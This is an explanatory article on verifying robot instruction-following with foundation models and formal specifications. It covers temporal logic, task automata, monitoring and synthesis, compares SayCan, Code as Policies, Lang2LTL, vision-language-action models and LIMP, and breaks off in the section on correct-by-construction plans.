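# Verifying that robots follow complex instructions: foundation models, formal specifications and their limits

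## What does it mean to verify that a robot followed an instruction?

In robotics, instruction following means turning a request in ordinary language into physical behaviour. For most of the field's history, a robot could act only on requests that used words its engineers had defined. Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, have loosened that restriction. A large language model can parse a long, untidy sentence, and a vision-language model, which relates text to images, can look for an object that nobody listed in advance. People can therefore give robots instructions that name unfamiliar things, specify the order of steps and forbid something along the way. Verification means establishing whether the robot's behaviour met such an instruction, or will meet it.

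In one example from *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), a mobile robot was told to "bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it" and to "watch out for the robot in front of the toy". The robot had a geometric map of the space but no record of which objects were in it. It had to find the toy, drive there, pick it up, carry it to the whiteboard and put it down, while keeping away from the second robot.

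The robot could fail in several ways. It might drive to the whiteboard before it has the toy, or choose the wrong whiteboard if there are two. It might deliver the toy but brush past the other robot on the way, a failure that a photograph of the final scene would not show. The gripper might close without grasping the toy, and the robot might then go through the motions of carrying it across the room and putting it down. Someone might also have moved the whiteboard since the robot made its map.

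Sorting these failures requires asking whether the robot understood the request, whether the symbols in its plan match the scene, and whether its actions had their intended effects. The muddled order and the ignored prohibition may both come from a misunderstood request. The wrong whiteboard and the stale map are mismatches between symbol and scene, and the empty gripper is the result of a failed action.

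*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Brown University, uses the slightly different categories of intent, action and world. Intent covers whether the robot understood what the user meant, including which object, so confusing two whiteboards counts as a failure of intent. Action covers whether the robot's movements had the effects that the plan relied on. World covers whether the robot's internal picture of its surroundings still matches reality, especially after the robot has changed them. A robot that carries the toy away on Monday and looks for it in the old place on Tuesday has understood both requests but failed to update its map.

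Quartey uses "verifiable" to mean that the robot has explicit specifications and representations against which someone can check aspects of its behaviour. This is weaker than a proof that the robot will do the right thing. Formal reasoning establishes properties within a model, and only measurement can show how well the model fits the room. A plan can satisfy the wrong specification, and a robot's map can be consistent but out of date. A high success rate over many tasks also does not establish that the robot kept every constraint in a particular task.

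### Linear temporal logic

Verifying that a robot followed an instruction requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours count as correct. An English sentence makes a poor specification because two people can disagree about what counts as, for example, "watching out". For tasks with ordering requirements and prohibitions, roboticists often write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

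The smallest unit of the logic is the atomic proposition, a statement that is true or false at any given moment and that the logic does not break down further: "the robot is holding the toy", say, or "the robot is near the whiteboard". A trace lists, step by step, the set of propositions that are true. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use a robot that starts at a charging station in a lab, inside wifi range, and drives through a kitchen to a meeting room. Its trace begins

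{lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, …

Everything else about the journey, such as the speed or the exact path across the kitchen, has dropped out. Formulas describe traces, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (⇒) and four temporal operators:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
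- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Until does most of the work, so its exact definition matters. Write σ for a trace and "σ, t ⊨ φ" for "σ satisfies φ at step t". Then

σ, t ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a step j ≥ t such that σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, i ⊨ φ for every i with t ≤ i < j.

The other two long-range operators can be defined using U. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, which means "φ never fails".

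The definition differs from everyday English in two ways that matter for robots. First, "Don't go in until I call you" can be obeyed even if no call ever comes, whereas φ U ψ is false unless ψ eventually happens. Second, φ has to hold only *before* step j. Suppose r means that our robot is near the other robot, and d that it has delivered the toy. The obvious rendering of "watch out for the robot until you have delivered the toy" is (¬r) U d, which permits our robot to be near the other one at the moment of delivery. Quartey's pattern for avoidance up to a goal, (¬r) U (d ∧ ¬r), requires it to be clear of the other robot at that moment too.

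Small differences in notation can change what a formula requires. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, but the formula they print for its duties ends in ¬G epoxy, which requires only that the robot be off the epoxy for at least one step. The prohibition they describe in words is G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to be off the epoxy at every step. The slip does no harm in a tutorial, where the reader also has the English sentence, but a planner works only from the formula.

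Whether a robot satisfies a formula also depends on how the trace is constructed. The same example includes G(kitchen ⇒ X room), meaning that the meeting room comes right after every visit to the kitchen. This formula is reasonable for Tumova and colleagues because they add a step to the trace only when some proposition changes. They note that other researchers instead sample the robot's position at fixed intervals. A robot that stays in the kitchen for two samples then violates the formula, since the step after "kitchen" is "kitchen" again. LTL can express the order of steps, but not times in seconds or distances in metres. Those requirements need signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time intervals.

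### Kitchen, then fridge

Quartey works through a small example that shows how easily a sensible formula can miss the intended meaning. Write k for "the robot is in the kitchen" and f for "the robot is beside the fridge". "Go to the kitchen, then to the fridge" becomes

F(k ∧ F f),

or in words: at some point the robot is at the kitchen, and from that point on it is at some point at the fridge.

A program can convert this formula into a task automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the task the robot has done. This one has three states. In state 2, the starting state, the robot still has to visit the kitchen. In state 1, it has been to the kitchen and still has to visit the fridge. In state 0, the task is complete. At each step, the propositions that are true determine the automaton's next state, which can be the same as its current one.

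| What the robot does | States of the automaton | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, corridor, fridge | 2 → 1 → 1 → 0 | Satisfied |
| Kitchen and fridge in the same step | 2 → 0 | Satisfied |
| Fridge, then kitchen | 2 → 2 → 1 | Not yet satisfied |
| Fridge, kitchen, fridge again | 2 → 2 → 1 → 0 | Satisfied |

In the last row, the robot goes to the fridge first, yet the formula is still satisfied, because a fridge visit in state 2 leaves the automaton in that state. Nothing in F(k ∧ F f) forbids an early visit. Replacing the inner F f with X F f rules out the simultaneous case in the second row but still allows the early visit. Forbidding it takes an explicit condition, for example ((¬f) U k) ∧ F f, which prohibits visiting the fridge before the kitchen and requires a fridge visit at some point.

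Which formula is right depends on why the person asked. Someone who wants a drink won't mind if the robot takes a detour past the fridge. But the same words might come from someone who wants the robot to clean its gripper in the kitchen before it touches food, and for them the detour matters. Quartey concludes that fluent language and a plausible list of subgoals don't establish that a translation has captured the intended constraint. The automaton can't reveal a mistranslation, because it is built from the formula. It also doesn't locate the fridge or move the robot. It relies on other parts of the system for the truth values of k and f at each step, and if those are wrong, the progress it tracks can be wrong too.

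### What a finite run can settle

LTL describes infinite traces, but robot runs are finite. For some requirements this makes no difference. Once the robot has been to the kitchen and then to the fridge, F(k ∧ F f) is satisfied whatever happens next. A finite beginning with this property is a *good prefix*, and a formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has one. Co-safe formulas suit robot tasks that are meant to end, and they make planning easier because a finite automaton can decide them. LIMP, a system by Quartey, Rosen and colleagues that translates instructions into temporal logic and plans from the result, can plan only for co-safe formulas.

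By contrast, no finite run can prove an unbounded "never". If the robot has stayed clear of the other robot for an hour, or even a year, it has not broken the requirement G ¬r, but it has not yet satisfied it either, because the next step could break it. A finite run can disprove a "never", however. In *Model checking of safety properties*, Kupferman and Vardi use the fact that every violation of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, already shows in a finite "bad prefix", so a checker can search for those prefixes directly.

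A program that monitors a run therefore needs a third verdict besides true and false. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, introduced a three-valued interpretation of LTL. The verdict is true if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. The following are the verdicts for the toy and the whiteboard, with one surveillance task for comparison.

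| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite run prove it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the toy at some point | F d | Yes | No |
| Never go near the other robot | G ¬r | No | Yes |
| Stay clear until delivery, and deliver | (¬r) U (d ∧ ¬r) | Yes | Yes |
| Keep returning to the kitchen for ever | G F k | No | No |

So the translation of "watch out for the robot" determines whether anyone can ever confirm that the job was done as instructed. If it becomes an unbounded "never", compliance can't be confirmed, because the robot could still violate it later. If the prohibition is tied to the delivery, it has a definite answer when the toy reaches the whiteboard. The formula F d in the first row can't be refuted however long the robot delays, so in practice somebody has to add a deadline.

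### Four kinds of checking

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses the engineering definition of verification, which covers all techniques suitable for showing that a system satisfies its specification. Four of these techniques matter for robots, and they differ in what they need and how much they can show.

| Method | What it takes in | What it establishes |
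|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A complete model of the system, and a formula | Whether every run of the model satisfies the formula |
| Synthesis | A model of the robot and its surroundings, and a formula | A behaviour that satisfies the formula in the model, or the absence of one |
| Runtime monitoring | A formula, and the trace of one run so far | Whether that run satisfies the formula, breaks it, or has settled nothing yet |
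| Testing | A finite set of test cases, and a way to judge the results | How the system behaved in those cases |

Model checking starts from a system that has already been built or at least designed. The usual method builds an automaton for the *negation* of the formula and combines it with a model of the system. Any run the combination allows is a counterexample, and if there are none, every run of the model satisfies the formula. However, the checker typically has to cover the model's whole state space, which is often huge.

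Synthesis uses much the same methods to produce a behaviour instead of judging one. In Tumova and colleagues' version, the model is a graph of places and possible moves. The planner pairs every place with every state of the task automaton, so that "in the corridor, toy not yet collected" and "in the corridor, carrying the toy" become separate nodes. A move is legal only if the robot can make it and the automaton allows it. For a co-safe formula, the planner looks for a path to a node where the task is complete. For an endless task, it looks for a path into a loop that the robot can repeat for ever. Any path it finds satisfies the formula, so people call such a plan correct by construction. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues rely on this in LIMP instead of running a separate round of model checking. If the search finds nothing, no plan exists in that model, although the model may leave out moves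 that the robot could make.

How useful such a plan is outside the computer depends on what the model leaves unspecified. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on automatically generated robot supervisors, contrasts planning, which finds a sequence of actions from one fixed starting point, with reactive synthesis, which builds a controller that responds correctly to whatever the environment does at runtime. Reactive synthesis gives the stronger guarantee, but in a common form of it, that guarantee depends on assumptions the engineer writes down about the environment. The synthesised controller satisfies "if the assumptions hold, then the robot reaches its goals". If a visitor breaks an assumption, this statement is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will reach its goals.

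Monitoring doesn't need a model of the system. A monitor reads a finite trace and returns a verdict, so it can check a system whose internal workings nobody understands, which is useful when a large neural network controls the robot. Its coverage is limited, however, because a verdict on one run guarantees nothing about later runs. Monitoring in this strict sense also only detects violations. If the robot strays too close to its neighbour, the monitor reports it as it happens, and some other mechanism has to stop the robot. Testing also has limited coverage, but the tester chooses the situations, including ones that rarely arise in ordinary operation.

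Leucker and Schallhart wrote about software, where a monitor can usually read the program's variables directly. A robot's monitor has to rely on perception for a fact such as "near the other robot", which comes from a camera and a detector. If the detector misses the other robot, the monitor will report no violation even if one occurred. Synthesis has the same weakness earlier, because the planner avoids only the obstacles that perception has put on the map. Quartey therefore treats a correct-by-construction plan as correct relative to its specification, its grounding (the link from each symbol to the thing it stands for) and its model of what actions do. The proof can be valid even if all three are wrong.

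### From structured English to foundation models

Roboticists had working methods for planning from formal specifications well before they had working methods for translating language into them. In 2009, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a method for generating reactive robot controllers from temporal logic, using a restricted class of formulas to keep the computation manageable. The LTLMoP toolkit followed in 2010 and let users state a robot's goals in structured English, which the software mapped onto formulas. A fixed mapping leaves little room for misinterpretation, but users have to keep to the phrases the software supports. They also need to know why a request is impossible, a problem that *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) addressed. Synthesis fails exactly when no controller can achieve the specified behaviour, and the paper's method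 extracts a minimal explanation of the conflict, whereas earlier tools identified the offending part of the specification only roughly.

Translating free-form English into formulas required machine learning, and the first obstacle was a lack of data. Supervised systems needed thousands of sentences paired with correct formulas, which are hard to collect because few people can write them. *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications* (Patel, Pavlick and Tellex, 2020) instead trained a model on sentences paired with paths through a map. The model proposed a formula, a program checked it against the path step by step, and the model received a reward if the path satisfied it. The trained model interpreted commands correctly 76.9% of the time on average. The reward doesn't guarantee a correct formula, since a path that rounds a lake and ends at an intersection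 also satisfies the much weaker formula "eventually reach the intersection". When the translation is wrong, as it was for almost a quarter of the commands, a planner that follows the formula exactly will still carry out the wrong task. From about 2023, large language models made special training largely unnecessary, because they could often translate an ordinary sentence into a formula when prompted with a few worked examples. Systems such as Lang2LTL still needed someone to supply a map with the landmarks already labelled. LIMP removed that requirement by using a vision-language model to find the objects mentioned in the instruction.

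## How do foundation models turn an instruction into behaviour?

LIMP is one of many systems that use a foundation model to help turn a person's request into robot movements. These systems differ mainly in what the model produces: a selection from the robot's existing skills, a computer program, a formal specification for a planner, or the movements themselves. The type of output largely determines what people can check before the robot moves.

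The differences between the systems show in a short instruction from LIMP's test set, "Go to the television but avoid the tree," which contains one goal and one prohibition. The outputs below are illustrations in each system's format, not recorded responses.

### Choosing among skills

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot can't operate one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by restricting the model's choices to skills the robot already had. A skill is a reusable behaviour, such as "pick up the sponge", with conditions for starting and stopping. The system, SayCan, ran on a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen.

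SayCan gives every skill a score:

score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

Here i is the instruction, ℓ is the skill's description, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and c means that the skill succeeds. The language model supplies the first factor, the probability that ℓ is the right next step. The second factor estimates feasibility, and the team trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards success over many attempts. Multiplying the two assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, then SayCan adds that skill's description to the prompt and scores the options again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

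Suppose "go to the television" has a language score of 0.7 and "go to the tree" has 0.1, and the robot could manage either with probability 0.9. The products are 0.63 and 0.09, so the output is

1. go to the television
2. done

The chosen skill has the right destination but omits the prohibition. "Avoid the tree" can lower the score of "go to the tree", but it can't change the path the robot takes when it executes "go to the television". An engineer could add a skill for reaching the television while avoiding the tree, but the list would need an entry for every pairing of a destination with something to avoid. SayCan also had trouble with negation when it chose objects, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues improved this by having the model write an explanation before choosing, but that doesn't help when the prohibition concerns the path. When Quartey and colleagues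 adapted SayCan for comparison with LIMP, their prompt mentioned logical operators, which gives the model a way to write "not near the tree".

Ahn and colleagues call the result an interpretable plan. Anyone can read it, and the scores of the rejected skills show how close each decision was. However, SayCan picks each step based on the robot's current state, so only the first step is fixed before the robot moves.

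Human raters judged SayCan on 101 instructions. In a replica kitchen, they accepted 84% of its plans and 74% of its executions. In the real kitchen, they accepted 81% and 60%. With added skills for drawers, SayCan produced correct plans for all 21 requests but the robot completed only 33% of them, so checking the plans would not have caught the failures.

### Writing a program

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to turn instructions into Python code that controls a robot. The prompt contains a few worked examples, each with an instruction written as a comment and the matching code underneath. The new instruction is added as another comment, and the model writes the code for it. That code can use an object detector to locate an object, do arithmetic with the location and call functions that move the robot. It can also contain loops, so "move right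 until you see the apple" becomes a few lines that keep checking the camera. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the system prompts the model to write that function too.

For the television and the tree, the model might write:

```python
# go to the television but avoid the tree.
tree = get_pos("tree")
path = plan_path(robot.position, get_pos("television"))
for point in path:
    if distance(point, tree) > 1.0:
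        robot.move_to(point)
```

This is much more informative than the list of skills because a reader can see that the program looks up the tree's position and implements "avoid" as "stay more than a metre away". The program also has a bug that is easy to miss. It skips the points near the tree, but the robot then drives directly from the last point before the gap to the first point after it, which may take it right past the trunk. Running the program in a simulator with a tree in the way would probably catch this.

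The automatic check that Liang and colleagues describe is much narrower. Before running the code, their system rejects import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to two Python functions that execute arbitrary text as code. These rules protect the computer but not the tree. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a response is correct, and that their method assumes every instruction is feasible.

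A model that writes programs doesn't need new robot data for each new instruction. In simulated tabletop tests, Liang and colleagues compared their system with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On instructions and object attributes that neither had seen before, the generated programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks and 62% of the spatial reasoning tasks, while CLIPort completed almost none. On familiar spatial tasks, CLIPort did better, completing 97% compared with 89% for the programs. The programs can only do what the available functions allow. For instance, no perception function at the time could detect whether a path was "bumpy", so a program couldn't act on that word.

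### Writing a specification

Lang2LTL, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, produces a temporal logic formula and leaves the choice of route to a planner. It works in three steps:

1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to places, here "the television" and "the tree".
2. The system matches each phrase to a landmark in a database. It converts the phrase and the landmark descriptions into vectors and takes the landmark whose vector points in the most similar direction.
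3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which gives "Go to A but avoid B". A second, smaller model translates this into F A ∧ G ¬B, and the system puts the landmarks back.

The result is

F television ∧ G ¬tree.

With the letters, the translation model can learn a sentence pattern once and apply it to landmarks that were not in its training data. Each landmark in the database also has a function that computes, from the robot's state, whether the corresponding proposition is true. The planner combines the formula's automaton with the map and searches for a route.

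The prohibition is now a separate requirement that does not depend on any particular route. It is an unbounded "never", so it still applies after the robot has reached the television. If the person meant it to apply only during the journey, the formula should be (¬tree) U (television ∧ ¬tree).

The formula doesn't specify how close the robot must be to count as "at the tree"; the function in the database does. The formula also doesn't show whether a phrase was matched to the wrong place. For example, if the map contains two Starbucks branches with the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random.

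Liu and colleagues report that Lang2LTL produced the correct grounded formula for 81.83% of commands in 21 cities that it had no training data for. They also ran it on Spot, a four-legged robot, and compared it with Code as Policies. Lang2LTL handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 that were impossible to satisfy, for which the planner aborted. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 and didn't explicitly recognise the impossible ones. The comparison is probably biased towards Lang2LTL, because the 52 appear to be the commands that it had got right. The main text mentions failures but doesn't give their number. Code as Policies coped better than Lang2LTL with rephrased commands.

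### Producing movements directly

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, objected that systems like SayCan use what a model has learned from the web only for high-level planning, so the separate controllers that move the robot don't benefit from it. They instead trained a vision-language model to output the movements, which made it a vision-language-action model (VLA).

RT-2 treats movements as text. At each step, it outputs eight numbers. Six describe how the robot's hand should shift and rotate, one sets the gripper, and one signals whether the task is finished. For every quantity except the finish signal, the researchers divided the range into 256 equal bins, so the model can express each value as a bin number. They then trained the model on robot demonstrations mixed with the web data from its original training. When the robot runs, the model receives a camera image and the instruction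 and outputs the numbers. The robot moves slightly, and the cycle repeats with a new image. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran at one to three cycles a second.

RT-2's numbers control an arm, so the television instruction needs a similar policy that drives a wheeled base. Its first output might be

0 171 128 119

which stands for "not finished", a forward speed, almost no sideways movement and a slight turn. If forward speed ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 metres per second, bin 171 means about 0.17 metres per second. Nothing in the output refers to the television or the tree. The robot may be starting a careful detour, or the policy may have ignored half of the instruction, and the first command could be the same in both cases. Even RT-2's authors print a sample output with seven numbers where their format requires eight, a slip that is easy to overlook in a string like this.

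*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source model of this type with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. A visual encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model outputs the action. Anyone can download and study the parameters, but they don't provide a readable statement of the policy's goal. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes OpenVLA as receiving only the current image and the instruction, with no history, so it has nothing like the task automaton's record of progress. If the camera image is the same before and after the kitchen visit, the policy can't distinguish the two moments.

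Later designs mostly changed how the numbers come out. π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, generates continuous movements by flow matching. It starts from a random candidate a₀ and improves it in K small steps:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + (1/K) · v(aₖ, k/K, image, instruction)

The function v is a trained network that gives the direction in which to change the candidate. It is often called a velocity, but it is unrelated to the robot's speed. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) modified OpenVLA to output continuous values too, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that this version also predicts several future actions at once. This allows slightly more checking, because a program that knows the tree's position can compare the next few movements with it. The survey also describes a design in which the vision-language part runs less often than the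 part that generates actions. A learned vector passes between them, and a person can't read it as a plan.

### What each output exposes

The table compares what can be checked from each output before the robot moves.

| Output | What a person can check | What a program can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of skills | The next step and the alternatives to it | Whether the skill exists and its estimated chance of success | The path taken within a skill |
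| Program | The logic, the objects named and the distances chosen | Syntax, banned calls, unit tests and simulated runs | Whether the detector will find the right objects |
| Formula | The goal, the prohibition and the order of steps | Grammar, contradictions and whether the map allows a route | Whether the landmarks and the map match the world |
| Movement commands | Almost nothing about the task | Valid values, speed limits and short-range collisions | Whether the policy has taken the prohibition into account |

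Proponents of learned policies accept the last row in exchange for breadth and dexterity. Brohan and colleagues report that RT-2 could place an object on a particular number or icon, although the robot demonstrations contained no such task. When prompted to reason in steps, it could also choose a rock as an improvised hammer. This knowledge came from the web, but its movements still came from the demonstrations, which 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. Demonstrations are appealing for tasks such as folding cloth, because hardly anyone could write down the necessary movements as rules.

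Specifications are useful because people often care about how a job gets done as well as how it ends. Lang2LTL's senior author, Stefanie Tellex, told Brown University that she wanted people to be able to give robots "very rich, detailed, precise instructions". One of the team's examples was to visit a desk exactly twice, but not before the bookshelf. Quartey adds that planning can also handle a wide range of tasks. For example, a planner that can move a book from a table to a sofa can also work out how to move the book and a vase, without anyone writing a procedure for the pair. But someone has to supply the symbols, the map and a model of what each skill does. Lang2LTL is also limited to navigation.

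SayCan can only use the skills on its list, but a better language model improves its plans. When Ahn and colleagues replaced one model with a stronger one, the share of correct plans rose from 70% to 84% with the same robot and skills.

### Current systems

By 2026, many systems combine these approaches. The typical VLA surveyed in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) consists of a vision-language model, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and a separate component that generates actions, often by diffusion or flow matching. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) also covers Octo, a much smaller model built from scratch for robots and trained on 800,000 episodes.

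Methods that write robot programs have changed more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a program, run it, examine the failure and repair the code. One such system, ASPIRE, raised average success on a manipulation benchmark from 14% to 62% with tools for recording and rerunning attempts and a library of past repairs. Reported scores for several of these systems are much higher than those published for policies trained on demonstrations. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes other systems that make generated programs easier to constrain. Code-BT, for example, converts them into behaviour trees, a standard structure for organising a robot's actions and its responses to failure.

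These agents depend on knowing whether an attempt worked, and automatic judges often get this wrong. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 failure detectors based on vision-language models, in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty. Code is discrete, while physical movement is continuous and partly random, so a correct line such as "close the gripper" can still leave the robot holding nothing.

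Other systems pair a reasoning model with a VLA. In Harness VLA, which Li and colleagues also describe, a language model plans the task and issues structured calls to conventional control functions and to a VLA whose parameters stay fixed. For the television instruction, the planner could call a navigation function with the tree marked as a forbidden area, and a program could check that call. The planner could also pass the VLA the words "go to the television", and the prohibition would then be lost, as it was with SayCan. A person who read the call would notice the omission. If the call did include the tree, they would still have to rely on the VLA to avoid it. Because each call runs as soon as the planner issues it, there is no complete plan to review beforehand.

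The evidence for these systems comes mainly from research settings. SayCan's trials took place in an office kitchen and a replica of it, Lang2LTL's robot worked in two indoor spaces with eight landmarks each, and ASPIRE's benchmark figures come from simulation. Such trials can show that a method works under the conditions tested, but not how often it would work in routine use in a home or a warehouse.

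## How does LIMP turn an instruction into a plan, and how well does it work?

LIMP stands for Language Instruction grounding for Motion Planning. Like Lang2LTL, it plans from a formula, but it needs no labelled landmarks, and its tasks can include picking things up and putting them down.

Before it receives an instruction, the robot drives around the space with a camera that records colour and depth. It uses these recordings to build a three-dimensional map of surfaces, and stores each image with the position where it took it. When somebody gives an instruction, LIMP translates it into a formula, searches the stored images for the objects named in the formula, and plans a sequence of routes and skills.

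### From the sentence to the formula

Quartey and colleagues prompt a language model, GPT-4, twice for each instruction. The first prompt asks for ordinary LTL and includes a few worked examples. LIMP picks these from an existing dataset of English sentences paired with formulas, choosing the sentences most similar to the new instruction. For the plush toy, the model returned

F(green_plush_toy ∧ F(whiteboard ∧ ¬robot)).

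This draft puts the toy before the whiteboard and marks the other robot as something to avoid, but it includes no steps for picking anything up or putting it down. It also isn't clear what it would mean for "green_plush_toy" to be true.

The second prompt contains the instruction, the draft and three functions that match the robot's skills:

- near[x]: the robot is near x.
- pick[x]: the robot picks up x, which it can do only when it is near x.
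- release[x, y]: the robot puts x down at y, which it can do only when it is near y.

Each x or y is a referent descriptor, LIMP's notation for an object picked out by its spatial relations. For example, whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy) means "the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy". The prompt lists eight such relations, and the model can nest them. Its final answer for the plush toy was

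F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))),

with these meanings:

- A: the robot is near the toy, written near[green_plush_toy]
- B: it picks up the toy, written pick[green_plush_toy]
- C: it is near the right whiteboard, written near[whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)]
- D: it is near the other robot, written near[robot::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)]
- E: it puts the toy down at that whiteboard, written release[green_plush_toy, whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)]

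The robot first gets near the toy, then picks it up, then gets near the whiteboard but not the other robot, and then puts the toy down at the whiteboard. The paper prints the relation in E as "infrontof", which is not one of the eight names the prompt allows. A strict parser would reject this, though a person wouldn't notice it.

The second prompt also allows the model to change the structure of the draft, and one of its five worked examples shows why. The instruction is to visit a chair that stands between a green laptop and a yellow box, where the box is under a play toy. The draft turns every noun into a destination:

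F(green_laptop ∧ F(yellow_box ∧ F(play_toy ∧ F chair))).

A robot that followed this formula would go to all four objects. The corrected formula has a single destination, the chair, and uses the other three objects only to describe it. The prompt also lets the model add an object that the instruction needs but doesn't mention, such as a bin for "throw away the bag of chips".

LIMP can write formulas that its planner can't use. The planner needs a co-safe formula, which rules out an unbounded "never" such as Lang2LTL's G ¬tree. In the plush toy formula, the prohibition ¬D instead appears next to the goal C, and the whole formula remains co-safe.

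### From the formula to a route

LIMP converts the formula into a task automaton. For the plush toy, the automaton needs five states, numbered here from 4 (nothing done) to 0 (task complete). The conditions in the table follow the pattern that Quartey and colleagues give for a shorter version of the instruction that leaves out the other robot.

| Change of state | Condition | What the planner adds |
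|---|---|---|
| 4 → 3 | A ∧ ¬B | A route to the toy |
| 3 → 2 | B ∧ ¬(C ∧ ¬D) | The pick skill |
| 2 → 1 | C ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬E | A route to the whiteboard |
| 1 → 0 | E | The release skill |

The automaton also allows shortcuts, such as going directly from state 4 to state 2 if A and B become true in the same step. LIMP ignores these shortcuts and advances one state at a time, which is why the first condition includes ¬B.

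When the next change of state requires a skill, the planner adds that skill to the plan. When it requires movement, LIMP first makes a task progression semantic map, which is a copy of the robot's map with added points that show where the robot should end up and where it must not go.

Let q be the automaton's current state and q′ the next state on the chosen path. For each object in the condition, LIMP fills a sphere of radius θ around the object's position with a grid of points. For each point g, it works out Q(g), the set of propositions that would be true if the robot were there. It then applies δ, the automaton's transition function, to see which state would follow:

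- value(g) = 1 if δ(q, Q(g)) = q′. The point is a goal.
- value(g) = −1 if δ(q, Q(g)) is an undesired state. The point is forbidden.
- value(g) = 0 otherwise. The point is neutral.

According to the paper, a point is forbidden if it would violate the automaton or lead to a state other than the desired one, and neutral if it wouldn't affect the automaton.

The kitchen and fridge formula, F(k ∧ F f), shows a side effect of this rule. Suppose the fridge is close enough to the point representing the kitchen that their spheres overlap. A robot in the overlap would satisfy k and f at the same time, which would take the automaton straight from state 2 to state 0 and complete the task. But LIMP's next target is state 1, so it marks the overlap as forbidden, and the robot follows a plan that is correct but longer than necessary.

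The plush toy formula raises a more serious question about whether the rule, as described, would keep the robot away from the other robot. On the way to the whiteboard, the automaton is in state 2. At a point near the other robot but not near the whiteboard, D is true and C is false, so the automaton stays in state 2 and the point should be neutral. Yet on the project's website, Quartey and colleagues show red circles around the other robot and describe the route as avoiding it. The published pseudocode calls a function to test whether a state is undesired but doesn't define that function, so the working system may apply a stricter test than the paper describes.

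A stricter test preserves the guarantee, since a route that stays away from the other robot also satisfies the formula. But the robot then keeps its distance along the way because of the test rather than the formula. The pattern (¬D) U (C ∧ ¬D) would make the formula itself require that distance, because going near the other robot would put the automaton in a state from which it could never finish, and the rule as written would give those points −1.

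The radius θ sets both how close the robot must get to an object to reach it and how far away it must stay to avoid it. With θ at one metre, the robot has reached the whiteboard when it is a metre away, and it may pass another robot at 1.1 metres. Raising θ to two metres gives the other robot more room, but also lets the robot stop two metres short of the whiteboard. An engineer can set θ, or the language model can infer it from the instruction. LIMP measures distance from the centre of the object as the camera saw it. The ends of a three-metre sofa therefore lie outside a one-metre sphere, and a robot told to avoid the sofa could drive right past one end.

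For a robot that drives on a floor, LIMP flattens the marked map into two dimensions and treats forbidden areas as walls. A standard motion planner, Fast Marching Tree (FMT*), then looks for a route. It samples many positions and grows a tree of collision-free connections from the robot until it reaches the goal area. Each route starts where the previous one ended. If FMT* finds no route, LIMP backtracks and tries again.

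Quartey and colleagues describe their planner as complete, meaning that it finds a plan if one exists, though not necessarily an efficient one. This seems inconsistent with using FMT*, which works from a finite sample of positions and can miss a narrow gap. The claim is more plausible for the search through the automaton than for the search through the room.

The two manipulation skills are simple. To pick something up, the robot takes a new photograph, finds the object in it and passes the pixel at the object's centre to grasping software from Boston Dynamics, which makes the Spot robot. To release the object, the robot gently moves its arm up or down, depending on the height of the receiving surface, and lets go.

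### What "correct by construction" covers

In the original paper, Quartey and colleagues write that the automaton can generate a plan "guaranteed to be correct-by-construction". In a later, shorter version, Quartey and colleagues write of a "verifiably correct task and motion plan". The reasoning behind both phrases goes roughly like this:

1. The automaton accepts exactly the finite runs that settle the formula as true.
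2. The task plan is a path through the automaton that ends in the accepting state.
3. Each route ends at a point that triggers the next change of state, and it avoids every point that would trigger a wrong one.
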